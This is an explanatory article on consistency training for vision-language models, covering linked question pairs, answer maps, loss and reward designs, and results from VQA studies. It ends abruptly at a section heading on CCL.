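# Consistency training for vision-language models: making answers agree across reworded questions and altered images

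## What consistency training asks of a model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. Researchers often test such models with visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a question about an image. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (Jing, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a VLM contradicting itself on this task. Given a photograph of a baseball game, the model answered "Yes" when asked whether the batter had hit the ball. When asked whether the ball was flying towards or away from the batter, it answered "towards". A ball that the batter has just hit flies away from him, so a reader can tell that at least one answer is wrong without seeing the photograph.

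Training on agreement is attractive because checking two answers against each other takes only a rule, while checking whether an answer is correct takes a person or a trusted label. The two baseball questions form a linked pair, meaning two inputs whose correct answers determine each other. The pair's answer map is the rule that turns the correct answer to one into the correct answer to the other. Here it turns "yes" into "away" and "no" into "towards". Whether the map holds depends on the picture. If the batter has swung and missed, the ball is already past him and the rule fails, which is why Jing and colleagues define the link as an inference from one answer together with the visual context.

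Consistency training adds a loss or reward that favours answers fitting the answer map. A model trained this way should contradict itself less, but it may not answer more questions correctly or resist attempts to fool it.

### Accuracy, consistency and robustness

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Consistency is the share of linked pairs whose answers fit the answer map, whether or not those answers are correct. Adversarial robustness is worst-case accuracy, the share of questions that the model still answers correctly after an opponent has searched, within set limits, for a change that makes it fail.

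*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines accuracy, stability and adversarial robustness for an image classifier f, given an input x with correct label y. Accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y. Stability is the probability that f(ε(x)) = f(x), averaged over small changes ε of the sort that ordinary images undergo. It doesn't depend on y, because it compares the model only with itself. Adversarial robustness is the lowest probability that f(x + δ) = y across all pixel changes δ smaller than a budget b.

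A model's average accuracy across variants of an image can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy. Suppose every image in a test has 100 permitted variants, and the model answers 99 of them correctly. Its average accuracy is 99%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero, because an opponent who can try all 100 will always find the one it gets wrong.

Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) argue in *MM-R3*, a benchmark of reworded questions and altered images, that neither consistency nor robustness guarantees the other. A model that returns the same phrase for every input is perfectly consistent but neither accurate nor robust. Real models come close to this. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed VLMs two images and asked whether rotating the first could give the second. On handwritten English characters, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B rejected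 every pair, including the true rotations, and so scored exactly 50%.

Chou and colleagues also distinguish consistency from robustness by who makes the change. Their tests average over the different phrasings a cooperative user might happen to use, whereas a robustness test assumes an opponent. A model can also be robust without being consistent, because robustness usually counts only changes from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Many questions have several correct answers and many incorrect ones, and a model can switch between answers within either group without becoming less robust. For example, when asked why a horse wears shoes, it may answer "for grip" once and "to protect the hooves" the next time, which is inconsistent even though both answers are correct.

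The abstract of the same paper calls consistency a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for robustness, which contradicts this second half of the argument. The two claims can be reconciled when a question has only one correct answer, because a model that answers every permitted rewording correctly must then give the same answer each time. For open-ended questions, consistency is not necessary for robustness.

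High accuracy does force consistency on questions with a single correct answer. If a model gets the first question right in 95% of pairs and the second right in 95%, at most 10% of the pairs contain an error, so it gets both right in at least 90%. At 60% accuracy, the guarantee falls to 20%. Chou and colleagues judged the VLMs of 2024 to be far from accurate enough for this guarantee to mean much.

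Research on image classifiers offers some evidence about the gap between average and worst case. Adversarial logit pairing trains a classifier to give similar outputs for an image and for an attacked copy of it. Attackers had already bypassed this defence when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it on common changes such as blur, snow and slight tilts, but it still made the classifier substantially more stable under those changes. So training for agreement can make a model steadier in everyday use and still leave it open to deliberate attacks. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) records a stronger view, that robustness to additive attacks and robustness to rotations and translations are orthogonal concepts. Neither work concerns VLMs or rules out that some form of agreement training helps against some attacks.

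"Consistency" is also used more loosely, which can make this question look settled. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports gains against attacks across 22 benchmarks, but its two "consistency" components work at test time and do not train a model's answers to linked questions to agree. One pushes the model's reading of an image away from wrong descriptions that nearly fit, and the other stabilises predictions over several augmented views of the image.

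### Answers that must stay and answers that must change

A paraphrase should leave the answer alone. Mathematicians call this invariance: if t is the change, then f(t(x)) = f(x). Mirroring a photograph is different, because a cup to the left of a plate ends up to the right of it. Here the correct behaviour is equivariance, f(t(x)) = g(f(x)), where g is the answer map and swaps "left" with "right". Invariance is the special case in which g changes nothing. (Qiu and colleagues use "equivariance" in a more demanding sense, for a model that recognises the same content and also identifies the transformation.)

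A training method does harm if it fails to distinguish changes that should alter the answer from changes that should not. Penalising every changed answer would teach a model to keep answering "left" after the image is flipped. Testing only for invariance is also inadequate, because a model that ignores its input passes. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore tests models that score how well a caption fits an image on both whether the score holds steady when the caption is paraphrased and whether it drops when the caption names the wrong object, colour or number.

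In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked several VLMs 383 left-or-right questions, first with the original image and then with its mirror image. Mirroring reverses every correct answer, but the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer both times on 46.0% of the questions, compared with 6.3% for the newer Qwen3-VL-4B. Most of the repeated answers were "left". The smaller model answered "left" on 71.0% of the questions, although "left" was correct on only 47.8%. The benchmark always lists "left" first, so this pattern could come from a bias towards the first option rather than towards the word "left".

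### The four outcomes of a pair

Scoring both answers in a linked pair against the truth gives four possible outcomes: both correct, only the first correct, only the second correct, or both wrong. Readers can calculate how often each outcome occurred for the mirrored images from the shares and item counts that Cui and colleagues publish.

| Outcome, 383 questions | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
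| Both correct | 186 (48.6%) | 344 (89.8%) |
| Only the original image correct | 94 (24.5%) | 13 (3.4%) |
| Only the mirrored image correct | 82 (21.4%) | 11 (2.9%) |
| Both wrong | 21 (5.5%) | 15 (3.9%) |

The smaller model scores 73.1% on the original images alone, but it often answers the original correctly and the mirror image incorrectly. Its joint correctness, the share of pairs with both answers correct, is only 48.6%. The last row shows cases of wrong agreement, where the model answered "right" when the correct answer was "left", then "left" after the flip, when the correct answer was "right". Both answers are wrong, but they fit the answer map. With two options, consistency is the sum of the first and last rows, which is 54.0% for the smaller model and 93.7% for the larger.

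That sum can rise for a bad reason. Take 100 pairs of yes-or-no questions before and after some invented course of training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 60 | 55 |
| Only the first correct | 15 | 5 |
| Only the second correct | 15 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 35 |
| Consistency | 70% | 90% |
| Joint correctness | 60% | 55% |
| Accuracy over all 200 answers | 75% | 60% |

Twenty contradictory pairs now agree on the wrong answer, as do five pairs that used to be correct. This is a clear improvement under a loss that measures only agreement. Consistency figures therefore need to be reported with joint correctness, the share of pairs in which both answers are correct.

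When a question has more than two possible answers, a model can answer both versions of it wrongly and still contradict itself. For example, if a photograph shows three people, the model might count four under one wording and five under another. Jing and colleagues score a pair as consistent whenever both answers are correct or both are incorrect, so their measure can count such a contradiction as consistency. Under their definition, the share of pairs with two wrong answers equals the consistency score minus the share with two correct answers. For their 7-billion-parameter model, that is 73.36% minus 66.83%, or 6.53%.

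### Four kinds of change

Studies of consistency and robustness alter the input in ways that differ a good deal in what they demand of the model.

Rewording a question keeps its meaning, so the answer must stay the same. In an example from Chou and colleagues, "How old do you have to be in Canada to do this?" becomes a question about the minimum age requirement for the activity. Reversed or complementary questions, like the baseball pair, belong to the same family, but the expected answer must be derived from the original answer instead of simply repeating it.

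Misleading text contradicts the image, as in a question about the colour of a hat when nobody in the image wears one. The model should reject the false premise. A model that handles paraphrases well can still fail here by agreeing with the user.

Natural image changes come from cameras, weather and file formats. Hendrycks and Dietterich built their benchmark from 15 of them, including noise, several blurs, fog, frost and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) studies exposure shifts, blur and recompression that change a VLM's answer even though the image looks nearly identical. Its method tries to restore the model's original answer, which may have been wrong, so it targets consistency rather than accuracy.

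Bounded pixel attacks also leave the image looking the same, but an algorithm chooses the changes. It searches for the pattern of small pixel changes that most degrades this particular model's answers, under a cap that typically lets each colour value move only a few steps on its scale of 0 to 255. The result is called an adversarial perturbation because it is found by this kind of search. Changes to text can be adversarial too, since an opponent can try typing errors, synonyms or hundreds of paraphrases and keep whichever one works. A score averaged over random paraphrases is a poor guide to how often that opponent would succeed.

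### Turning agreement into a training signal

Counting agreements gives a poor signal for gradient-based training, because an answer either matches or does not. Many methods instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answers, commonly with the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same answers, it is the sum over all answers of P × log(P/Q), which is zero when the two are equal.

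Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1 under the original wording, and 0.6 and 0.4 under a paraphrase. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The loss still pulls the probabilities together, even though both wordings already produce the answer "yes". The divergence is about 0.31 in the opposite direction, so a method has to specify which distribution should move towards which. For a mirrored image, it must also apply the answer map first and compare the probability of "left" in one image with that of "right" in the other. The formula doesn't measure correctness, so two wordings that both put 0.9 on the wrong answer have a divergence of zero.

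Reinforcement learning scores complete answers. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, the model first produces a group of answers to one question, each of them a rollout. A reward function scores every rollout, and the algorithm converts the reward rᵢ of rollout i into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

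Training then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage. Clipping limits the size of each update, and a KL penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its estimate of the expected reward, whereas the older method PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, typically of similar size, to make that estimate.

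If one rollout in four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. When all four earn the same reward, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. The standard deviation is then zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. The training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

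Suppose the reward depends only on agreement with the model's answer to the linked question, and that answer is wrong. If three of four rollouts repeat the mistake and the fourth is correct, the three get a reward of 1 and the fourth gets 0. The correct rollout then has an advantage of −1.73, and the mistaken ones have +0.58 each. Once all four repeat the mistake, every advantage is zero, so this reward does nothing to correct it.

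## Making pairs of questions whose answers are linked

The KL loss and the agreement reward both rely on the answer map being correct. When the map is wrong for a pair, a model that answers both questions correctly counts as inconsistent, and training pushes it towards a mistake. The quality of training therefore depends heavily on how researchers make the pairs and how carefully they check them.

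### Six kinds of pair

| Kind | First input | Second input | Answer map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Is there a refrigerator?" | "Is there a fridge?" | Same answer |
| Reversed relation | "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" | "Is the plate to the right of the cup?" | Same answer |
| Negation | "Who wrote this book?", with two names to choose from | "Who did not write this book?", with the same two names | The other name |
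| Inferable answer | "Has the batter hit the ball?" | "Is the ball flying towards or away from the batter?" | yes → away, no → towards |
| Reordered options | "A. red, B. blue" | "A. blue, B. red" | A ↔ B |
| Mirrored image | A left-or-right question about a photograph | The same question about the mirrored photograph | left ↔ right |

Small changes in wording can change how one answer maps to the other. If the reversed question keeps the word "left" and asks "Is the plate to the left of the cup?", then "yes" must become "no". This rule fails when the cup is directly above the plate, because neither is to the left of the other and both correct answers are "no". The version in the table still holds in this case because it requires the two answers to match.

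Opposites cause the same trouble. *Learning from Lexical Perturbations for Consistent Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pairs "Are the buildings tall?" with "Are the buildings short?" and reverses the answer, but buildings of middling height are neither. The paper's rule that turns "full" into "empty" fails on a half-full glass, while "open" into "closed" is safer because a window is nearly always one or the other. Strict negation ("not tall") would fix the logic, but it doesn't match how people use English. A person who replies "yes" to "Isn't the window open?" usually means that it is open, so the answer does not flip.

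Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *NegVQA*, a benchmark of negated questions, by having the model choose between two answers. They had GPT-4o negate four-option multiple-choice questions, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" Three of the four names would then be correct, so they kept only the true author and one randomly chosen wrong name, which became the correct answer. GPT-4o judged 7,379 of 9,018 questions suitable for negation and rejected instructions such as "Find the value of x", which have no sensible negative.

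### A rule and the inputs on which it holds

The most careful definition of a linked pair comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency*. Their training system, SAGE, describes each way of making pairs as a triple (T_X, T_A, S). T_X transforms the input, meaning the image and question together. T_A is the answer map. S is the set of inputs on which the rule holds. Writing a*(x) for the correct answer to input x, the definition requires that

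a*(T_X(x)) = T_A(a*(x)) for every x in S.

Applying T_A to the correct answer for the original input must give the correct answer for the transformed input. T_A must also be one-to-one, so that each answer has exactly one partner.

With three options, the map can be more than a swap. Suppose the list "A. red, B. blue, C. green" becomes "A. blue, B. green, C. red". The map sends A to C, B to A and C to B, so a model that chose A from the first list should choose C from the second. The map doesn't work for an option such as "both A and B", whose meaning depends on the order of the list, so S has to leave such questions out.

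Many failures of a rule come from defining S carelessly. Suppose a photograph shows a shop sign reading "OPEN", and the question asks what the sign says. Mirroring the image reverses the letters, so a rule that expects the same answer now depends on reading backwards text. Liu and colleagues exclude text-reading questions from flips for this reason. A mirrored clock face is worse because it remains readable but shows a different time, such as nine o'clock instead of three.

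Direction words in the question cause a less obvious failure when an image is flipped horizontally. The answer to "What colour is the cup on the left?" is a colour, so swapping "left" and "right" in the answer changes nothing, but a different cup is on the left after the flip. The pair is valid only if "left" also becomes "right" in the question. Colour changes are also unsuitable for some questions. Turning a photograph grey should not affect a count of chairs, but it removes the answer to a question about a chair's colour.

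Rules can also be chained. For example, rotating an image by 180 degrees is the same as flipping it horizontally and then vertically, so the rotation's answer map swaps left with right and top with bottom. A chain is valid only if the original input meets the first rule's conditions and the transformed input meets the second's.

### Who writes the pairs

Substituting words by rule takes the least effort. Whitehead and colleagues took synonyms and paraphrases from PPDB, a database of more than 100 million paraphrases that software extracted from human writing, and antonyms from WordNet, a database of word senses. Applying these rules to an existing set of questions gave them 36,175 new ones. They used antonyms only in yes-or-no questions with openings like "Is the" and "Are these", where the answer is likely to depend on the adjective. Without that restriction, "What's near the open window?"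 would become "What's near the closed window?", and neither question has a yes-or-no answer to reverse.

Even the paraphrase rules allowed some links that hold in only one direction. Whitehead and colleagues accepted a substitution if PPDB marked the new phrase as equivalent to the old one or as entailed by it. With entailment, a "yes" to the original question implies a "yes" to the new one, but a "no" doesn't imply a "no". In an invented example, if the answer to "Is that a dog?" is "no", the answer to "Is that an animal?" may still be "yes".

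Rules can produce only the wordings that someone has listed. A question-generating model offers more variety, and cycle-consistency training includes one in the training loop. Whitehead and colleagues found that back-translation, which translates a question into another language and back, often changed its meaning. They also criticized human-written paraphrases because they cost more, tended to pad the original question with filler, and sometimes changed what it asked. They made these criticisms while presenting their own rule-based alternative.

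Writing inferable pairs takes knowledge that a word list doesn't hold, such as what a baseball does after a batter hits it. Jing and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write both questions and both answers from an image, its captions and a list of the objects in it. GPT-4.1 also proposed the pairs used to train their VLM, ConVLM. The answers in these training pairs are pseudo-answers, meaning that another model wrote them and no person checked them.

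SAGE instead has the VLM under training propose whole rules, each containing code for the transformation, the answer map and a test of which inputs qualify. The system runs the code on images with labelled questions and computes the second answer. No model has to guess the answer, but a mistake in a rule carries into every pair the rule produces.

### How often the pairs are right

Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of their negated questions by hand, including the two answer choices, and found 97 correct. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 91% and 99%. At 97%, about 220 of the 7,379 questions would be faulty. One of the three errors involved a question that had no sensible negation. In the other two, GPT-4o negated a condition stated in the question instead of the question itself. When the researchers answered 100 questions as a human baseline, they traced 2% to faulty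 conversion, which is consistent with the 3% error rate in the hand check.

For SAGE, Liu and colleagues report that of 60 proposed rules, 88.33% were valid (53 rules), 70.00% were novel (42) and 56.67% were useful (34). Before training, only 32 of 60 proposals had a correct answer map. Many of the failures were harmless, because code that does not run produces no pairs. The harmful ones run, apply to real questions and get the answer wrong. The published percentages decline steadily, which suggests that they count successive stages of one filter. If so, 7 of the 39 proposals that ran and applied had a wrong map before training, compared with 3 of 56 afterwards.

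An automatic checker screens these proposals. It can reject a left-right flip whose map fails to swap "left" and "right", but Liu and colleagues describe its checks as "not a proof of validity". The next filter could favour bad rules. SAGE admits a rule when the model gets exactly one member of the pair right on at least 10% of the pairs tested. A model that answered everything correctly would get both members of every valid pair right, so only rules that assign wrong answers in at least 10% of their pairs would pass. The problem is less severe with real models because they make many mistakes on valid pairs too, but a high failure rate alone cannot separate a hard rule from a broken one. SAGE admitted 28 of the 60 proposals, and the published percentages do not show whether any of those are broken.

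The questions Jing and colleagues generated needed much more repair. People who checked the candidate pairs for ConVBench, the test set that accompanies ConVLM, accepted 389 (57%) as written, made minor corrections to 150 (22%) and removed 147 (21%) because the link was incorrect or ambiguous. The counts add up to 686, which is also the stated size of the finished benchmark, but removing 147 pairs should have left 539. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide.

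Nobody checked the training pairs. They came from the same proposer as the benchmark's, but with a more general prompt and randomly sampled images, whereas Jing and colleagues chose most of the benchmark's images by caption keywords or the number of objects. The two sets may therefore have different error rates. Jing and colleagues report that the links in their generated pairs generally held but that the pseudo-answers were often wrong, frequently for both questions at once. When the link is sound but both pseudo-answers are wrong, a reward for agreement can still steer the model correctly, while a reward for matching the pseudo-answers does not. The agreement reward is itself wrong if the link doesn't hold.

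### Whether "logically equivalent" questions are equivalent

Jing and colleagues call their pairs logically equivalent, which in ordinary logic means that each answer determines the other. Their formal definition is weaker, requiring an inference in only one direction. They moved further from equivalence when they prompted GPT-4.1 for pairs in which the indirect answer is difficult to infer from the direct answer alone.

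In the baseball pair, a hit implies that the ball is moving away from the batter, but the reverse doesn't hold, because the ball can also move away after a miss or when the catcher throws it back to the pitcher. Of the four possible combinations of answers, only "yes, he has hit it" with "towards" is a contradiction. The VLM gave that combination, so the example shows a real inconsistency. A one-to-one answer map would also count "no" with "away" as inconsistent, even though those answers correctly describe a swing and a miss.

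Other pairs from the same work have the same gap:

- One pair asks whether there are more people on the pavement than cars on the road, then whether the number of people is greater or less than the number of cars. With three of each, "no" is correct for the first question and neither option is correct for the second.
- Another asks whether a clock shows afternoon, then whether the time is closer to lunchtime or midnight. Every afternoon hour before six is closer to lunchtime, but so is eleven in the morning.
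- An example in the prompt for training data asks whether a cake has the number 70 on it, then whether the cake is for the little girl beside it or for someone out of view. A "yes" points to someone else. A "no" says nothing about whose cake it is.

For the clock pair, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "no" to the afternoon question and "lunchtime" to the other. These answers are consistent, because both would be true at eleven in the morning, but Jing and colleagues present them as conflicting in their published case study. The clock showed afternoon, so the model got the first question wrong.

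SAGE's definition could cover the baseball pair if S were limited to photographs in which the batter has either made contact or is still waiting for the pitch. But sorting the photographs this way would take much the same knowledge as answering the questions. A simpler fix is to penalise a model only when its answers imply that the batter has hit the ball and is also still waiting for the pitch. This never penalises correct answers, but it is a weaker constraint, because a model that always answers that the batter has not hit the ball would satisfy it.

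### What invalid pairs cost

If a share v of the pairs in a test is invalid, meaning that the two correct answers do not fit the stated map, a model that answers every question correctly has a consistency of 1 − v. With 3% invalid pairs, it scores 97%. If the ConVBench checkers had kept the 21% of candidate pairs they removed, and all of those were invalid in this sense, the model would score 79%.

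Treating a one-way link as two-way does less harm, because the link then fails only on some images. In a set of 100 baseball photographs, 40 might show a hit, 40 a pitch on its way to the batter and 20 a ball that has gone past him. A model that answers every question correctly would score 80% under the two-way map and 100% under a rule that forbids only the impossible combination of answers.

In an invalid pair, any two answers that fit the map include at least one mistake, so training for consistency on such pairs rewards mistakes. A model that reaches 100% consistency on a test with 20% invalid pairs has therefore answered at least 10% of all the questions wrongly.

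Liu and colleagues prove that when every pair is valid, a model's average error rate over both questions is at least (1 − consistency)/2, because every contradiction contains at least one error. A consistency of 80% thus implies an error rate of at least 10%. If some pairs are invalid, the bound can fail. For the perfect model on the test with 20% invalid pairs, the formula would give an error rate of at least 10%, although the model makes no errors.

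A faulty map doesn't affect joint correctness if a person has labelled both questions separately, because the scoring then doesn't use the map. If the second label comes from applying the map to the first label, as in SAGE, a faulty map lowers joint correctness as much as it lowers consistency.

### Which shortcuts each kind of pair exposes

Even valid pairs can be too easy, because a model may satisfy the answer map through a habit unrelated to understanding the question or the picture. Each kind of pair detects different habits. In the table, "passes" means that the two answers fit the map, whether or not they are correct.

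| Kind of pair | Always gives the same word, such as "yes" or "left" | Always picks the first option | Ignores the image but guesses coherently from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Reversed relation, "left of" and "right of" | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Negation | Fails | Fails if the options keep their order | Passes |
| Inferable answer | Usually impossible, as the questions have different answers | Depends on the order of the options | Passes |
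| Reordered options | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Mirrored image, left-or-right question | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A model trained only on paraphrases can answer "yes" to everything and still be consistent. Adding negated questions prevents this and also reveals when a model ignores the word "not". In NegVQA, Molmo-1B answered 80.7% of the original two-option questions correctly but only 32.2% of the negated ones, where guessing would have scored about 50%. A model that never noticed the negation would score 19.3%, because it would get wrong exactly the questions it had previously got right, so Molmo-1B seems to have overlooked the negation much of the time. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation for the smaller models they tested in general.

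The baseball contradiction could also come from a habit of answering "yes" to yes-or-no questions and choosing the first option in other questions. A model with this habit would answer "yes" and "towards" regardless of where the ball is going. Reversing the order of "towards" and "away" would help distinguish this habit from a failure of reasoning.

The last column of the table matters most for a vision-language model. Suppose a model answers as if every window is closed, whatever the photograph shows. It says "no" when asked whether the window is open and "yes" when asked whether it is closed. Its answers agree across paraphrases, negations and reordered options, even though it hasn't used the image. Mirroring the image can expose a model that ignores images, but only if the question depends on direction, so that the correct answer changes while the text stays the same. A mirrored cat is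 still a cat, so a model that always answers "cat" will pass.

None of the pair types in the table detects a model that uses the image properly but swaps "left" and "right". Its answers to mirrored images and reversed questions agree with each other but are all wrong. Detecting the error requires a correct label for at least one of the questions.

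## Supervised losses that penalise disagreement

When researchers have a correct answer for each question, one loss can train for correctness and agreement together. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, use a simple version for yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Let p be the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" under the original wording, q its probabilities under a paraphrase, and y the correct answer. The loss is

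L = ½ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] + λ [−log p(y) − log q(y)]

The first part penalises disagreement by averaging the two directions of the KL divergence, so neither wording serves as the target for the other. The second part is cross-entropy, the usual loss in supervised training, which grows as the model gives the correct answer less probability. The weight λ sets how much correctness counts relative to agreement.

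For the earlier model, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under the other, the two divergences average 0.27. This disagreement term is the same whichever answer is correct, but the cross-entropy is 0.62 if the answer is "yes" and 3.22 if it is "no".

With only two possible answers, the disagreement term is half the difference in P(yes) times the difference in margin, where the margin is log P(yes) − log P(no). Here that is ½ × 0.3 × 1.79. A model that is certain of "yes" on every question therefore has a disagreement term of zero. The table compares four invented models on a set in which half the correct answers are "yes".

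| Model | Disagreement term | Cross-entropy per pair |
|---|---|---|
| P(yes) = 0.999 on everything | 0 | 6.91 |
| P(yes) = 0.5 on everything | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 on the correct answer under both wordings | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 on the correct answer under one wording, 0.6 under the other | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The disagreement term would change only the last model, even though that model answers every question correctly. Cross-entropy ranks the four models sensibly.

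Cross-entropy on both wordings of a question already favours agreement, so testing whether a disagreement penalty adds anything requires comparing it with ordinary training on the reworded questions. Few of the studies below include that comparison.

### Cycle consistency and its generated questions

Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, wanted a model to train on many wordings without paying people to write them. They trained a question generator alongside the answering model, and each training example went through a cycle:

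1. The answering model predicts an answer to the original question.
2. The generator takes the predicted answer probabilities, together with the image regions that the answering model attended to, and writes a new question.
3. The answering model answers the new question.

The loss adds the error on the original question, the mismatch between the generated and original questions (weight 1.0), and the error on the generated question (weight 0.5). The last term compares the model's answer to the generated question with the labelled answer to the original, so unlike the KL term, it never rewards two wrong answers for matching. Shah and colleagues note that the scheme amounts to data augmentation during training.

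Because the generator makes mistakes, Shah and colleagues added a filter. It keeps a generated question only if the answering model already gives the labelled answer to it, or if the question's encoding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of the original. They also waited 5,500 training steps before turning on the cycle, because two untrained networks can satisfy it by both producing nonsense.

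Feeding the generated questions back to the answering model helped only when they were filtered. On the standard VQA v2.0 test, the answering model BUTD scored 66.25%. Adding the generator alone raised this to 66.83%, feeding all its questions back lowered it to 62.18%, and filtering them raised it to 67.55%. The pattern was the same for two other models, Pythia and BAN, and unfiltered questions lowered each model's score by more than three points.

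Shah and colleagues then tested the models on rewordings written by people. Their Consensus Score, in the form used here, is the percentage of groups in which a model answers the original question and all three rewordings correctly.

| Model | Consensus Score before | With cycle consistency | Change in accuracy on the rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 34.47 | 42.55 | +1.36 |
| Pythia | 39.49 | 44.30 | +1.45 |
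| BAN | 39.87 | 48.18 | +0.72 |

The models answered only slightly more rewordings correctly, but their correct answers clustered on the same questions much more often, which is the effect consistency training should have.

### Penalising different reasoning steps

A model can reach the same answer to two wordings by different routes, and a loss on answers cannot detect this. The regulariser that Whitehead and colleagues published in 2020 compares the routes. It works on neural module networks, which answer a question by combining small sub-networks for tasks such as finding an object or describing it. A controller reads the question and gives every module a weight at each step. The penalty is

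λ × the sum over all steps t of d(w_t, w̃_t)

where w_t and w̃_t are the module weights for the original and the altered question, and d is the sum of the absolute differences. If the controller weights two modules 0.7 and 0.3 for one wording and 0.5 and 0.5 for the other, that step adds 0.4.

This design is appealing for questions with opposite meanings. "Are the buildings tall?" and "Are the buildings short?" call for different answers but the same steps, because the model must find the buildings and judge their height. The penalty therefore needs no answer map, and it still works when the buildings are neither tall nor short. A controller could bring the penalty to zero by using the same weights for every question, so the method also relies on cross-entropy. The published algorithm applies cross-entropy to original questions at every update and adds the penalty in about one update in five.

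Whitehead and colleagues measured the joint correctness of three networks on pairs made with their word-substitution rules.

| Network | Both correct, without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| StackNMN | 66.2 | 72.2 |
| HybridNet | 66.6 | 72.5 |
| XNM | 68.8 | 74.4 |

Accuracy on the ordinary VQA v2 questions rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points. For XNM, joint correctness improved most on single-word changes, rising from 76.0 to 84.7 on opposites and from 67.6 to 72.9 on synonyms. On multi-word paraphrases, it rose only from 60.7 to 61.8, and average accuracy fell slightly.

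The training pairs came from the same kinds of rule as the test pairs, which inflates these results. On the human rewordings that Shah and colleagues collected, XNM gained 0.7 points in accuracy and 0.4 in Consensus Score. Whitehead and colleagues suggest that people's rewordings include some word substitutions, but also changes in sentence structure and appeals to common sense that the rules never produce.

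### ConClaT and the contrastive loss

Kant, Moudgil and colleagues (2020), in *Contrast and Classify*, objected that cross-entropy treats each question separately, even when the training set contains several versions of it. Their method, ConClaT, adds a contrastive loss on the model's internal representation of an image and question. Let s be the cosine similarity between two representations. For a question i and a matching example j, the loss is

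−log [exp(s_ij/τ) / the sum over the other examples k in the batch of exp(s_ik/τ)]

where the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes close examples from distant ones. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch holds a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.8 and two unrelated questions with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2. The loss is 0.13. If the paraphrase's similarity falls to 0.6, the loss rises to 0.70.

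Unlike the KL term, the contrastive loss penalises a model that collapses all inputs to the same representation, because it also pushes apart questions with different answers. In the example, such a collapse makes every similarity 1 and the loss log 3, or 1.10.

ConClaT counts any example with the same answer as a match but gives paraphrases extra weight. Many of the non-matching examples are chosen to be difficult, such as another question about the same image or a similarly worded question with a different answer. Most training steps use cross-entropy, but at regular intervals a step uses the contrastive loss instead.

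Kant and colleagues generated paraphrases by back-translation, using 88 pairs of translation models. They discarded paraphrases whose similarity to the original question was below 0.95 and kept three per question, which gave about 1.6 million training examples in total. The similarity filter partly addresses Whitehead and colleagues' objection that back-translation often changes the meaning.

Their experiments separate the effect of the contrastive loss from the effect of the extra questions:

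| Model | Training data | Consensus Score | Accuracy on VQA v2.0 validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAN with cycle consistency | Generated questions | 48.18 | 66.77 |
| Newer transformer | Original questions only | 51.82 | 66.46 |
| Newer transformer | With back-translations | 52.36 | 66.31 |
| Newer transformer with ConClaT | With back-translations | 53.99 | 66.98 |

The contrastive loss added 1.63 percentage points to the Consensus Score, three times as much as the back-translations had added on their own. Even without consistency training, the newer transformer scored 3.64 points higher than BAN with cycle consistency. The full lead of 5.81 points over cycle consistency therefore comes mostly from the better base model.

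Kant and colleagues also trained the transformer on questions from the 2019 generator as ordinary extra data. The Consensus Score hardly changed (51.85), while validation accuracy fell by about two points to 64.50%. Adding the contrastive loss raised the Consensus Score to 52.31 and accuracy to 64.74%. Neither filtering nor the contrastive loss made these questions as useful as the back-translations.

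The order of training mattered more than any other choice tested. Training first on the contrastive loss and then on cross-entropy gave a Consensus Score of 49.20, worse than using no contrastive loss. Updating on both losses at once gave 53.63. Without the extra weight on paraphrases the score was 53.36, and with only random non-matching examples it was 53.42.

### CCL and the claimed 50% gain

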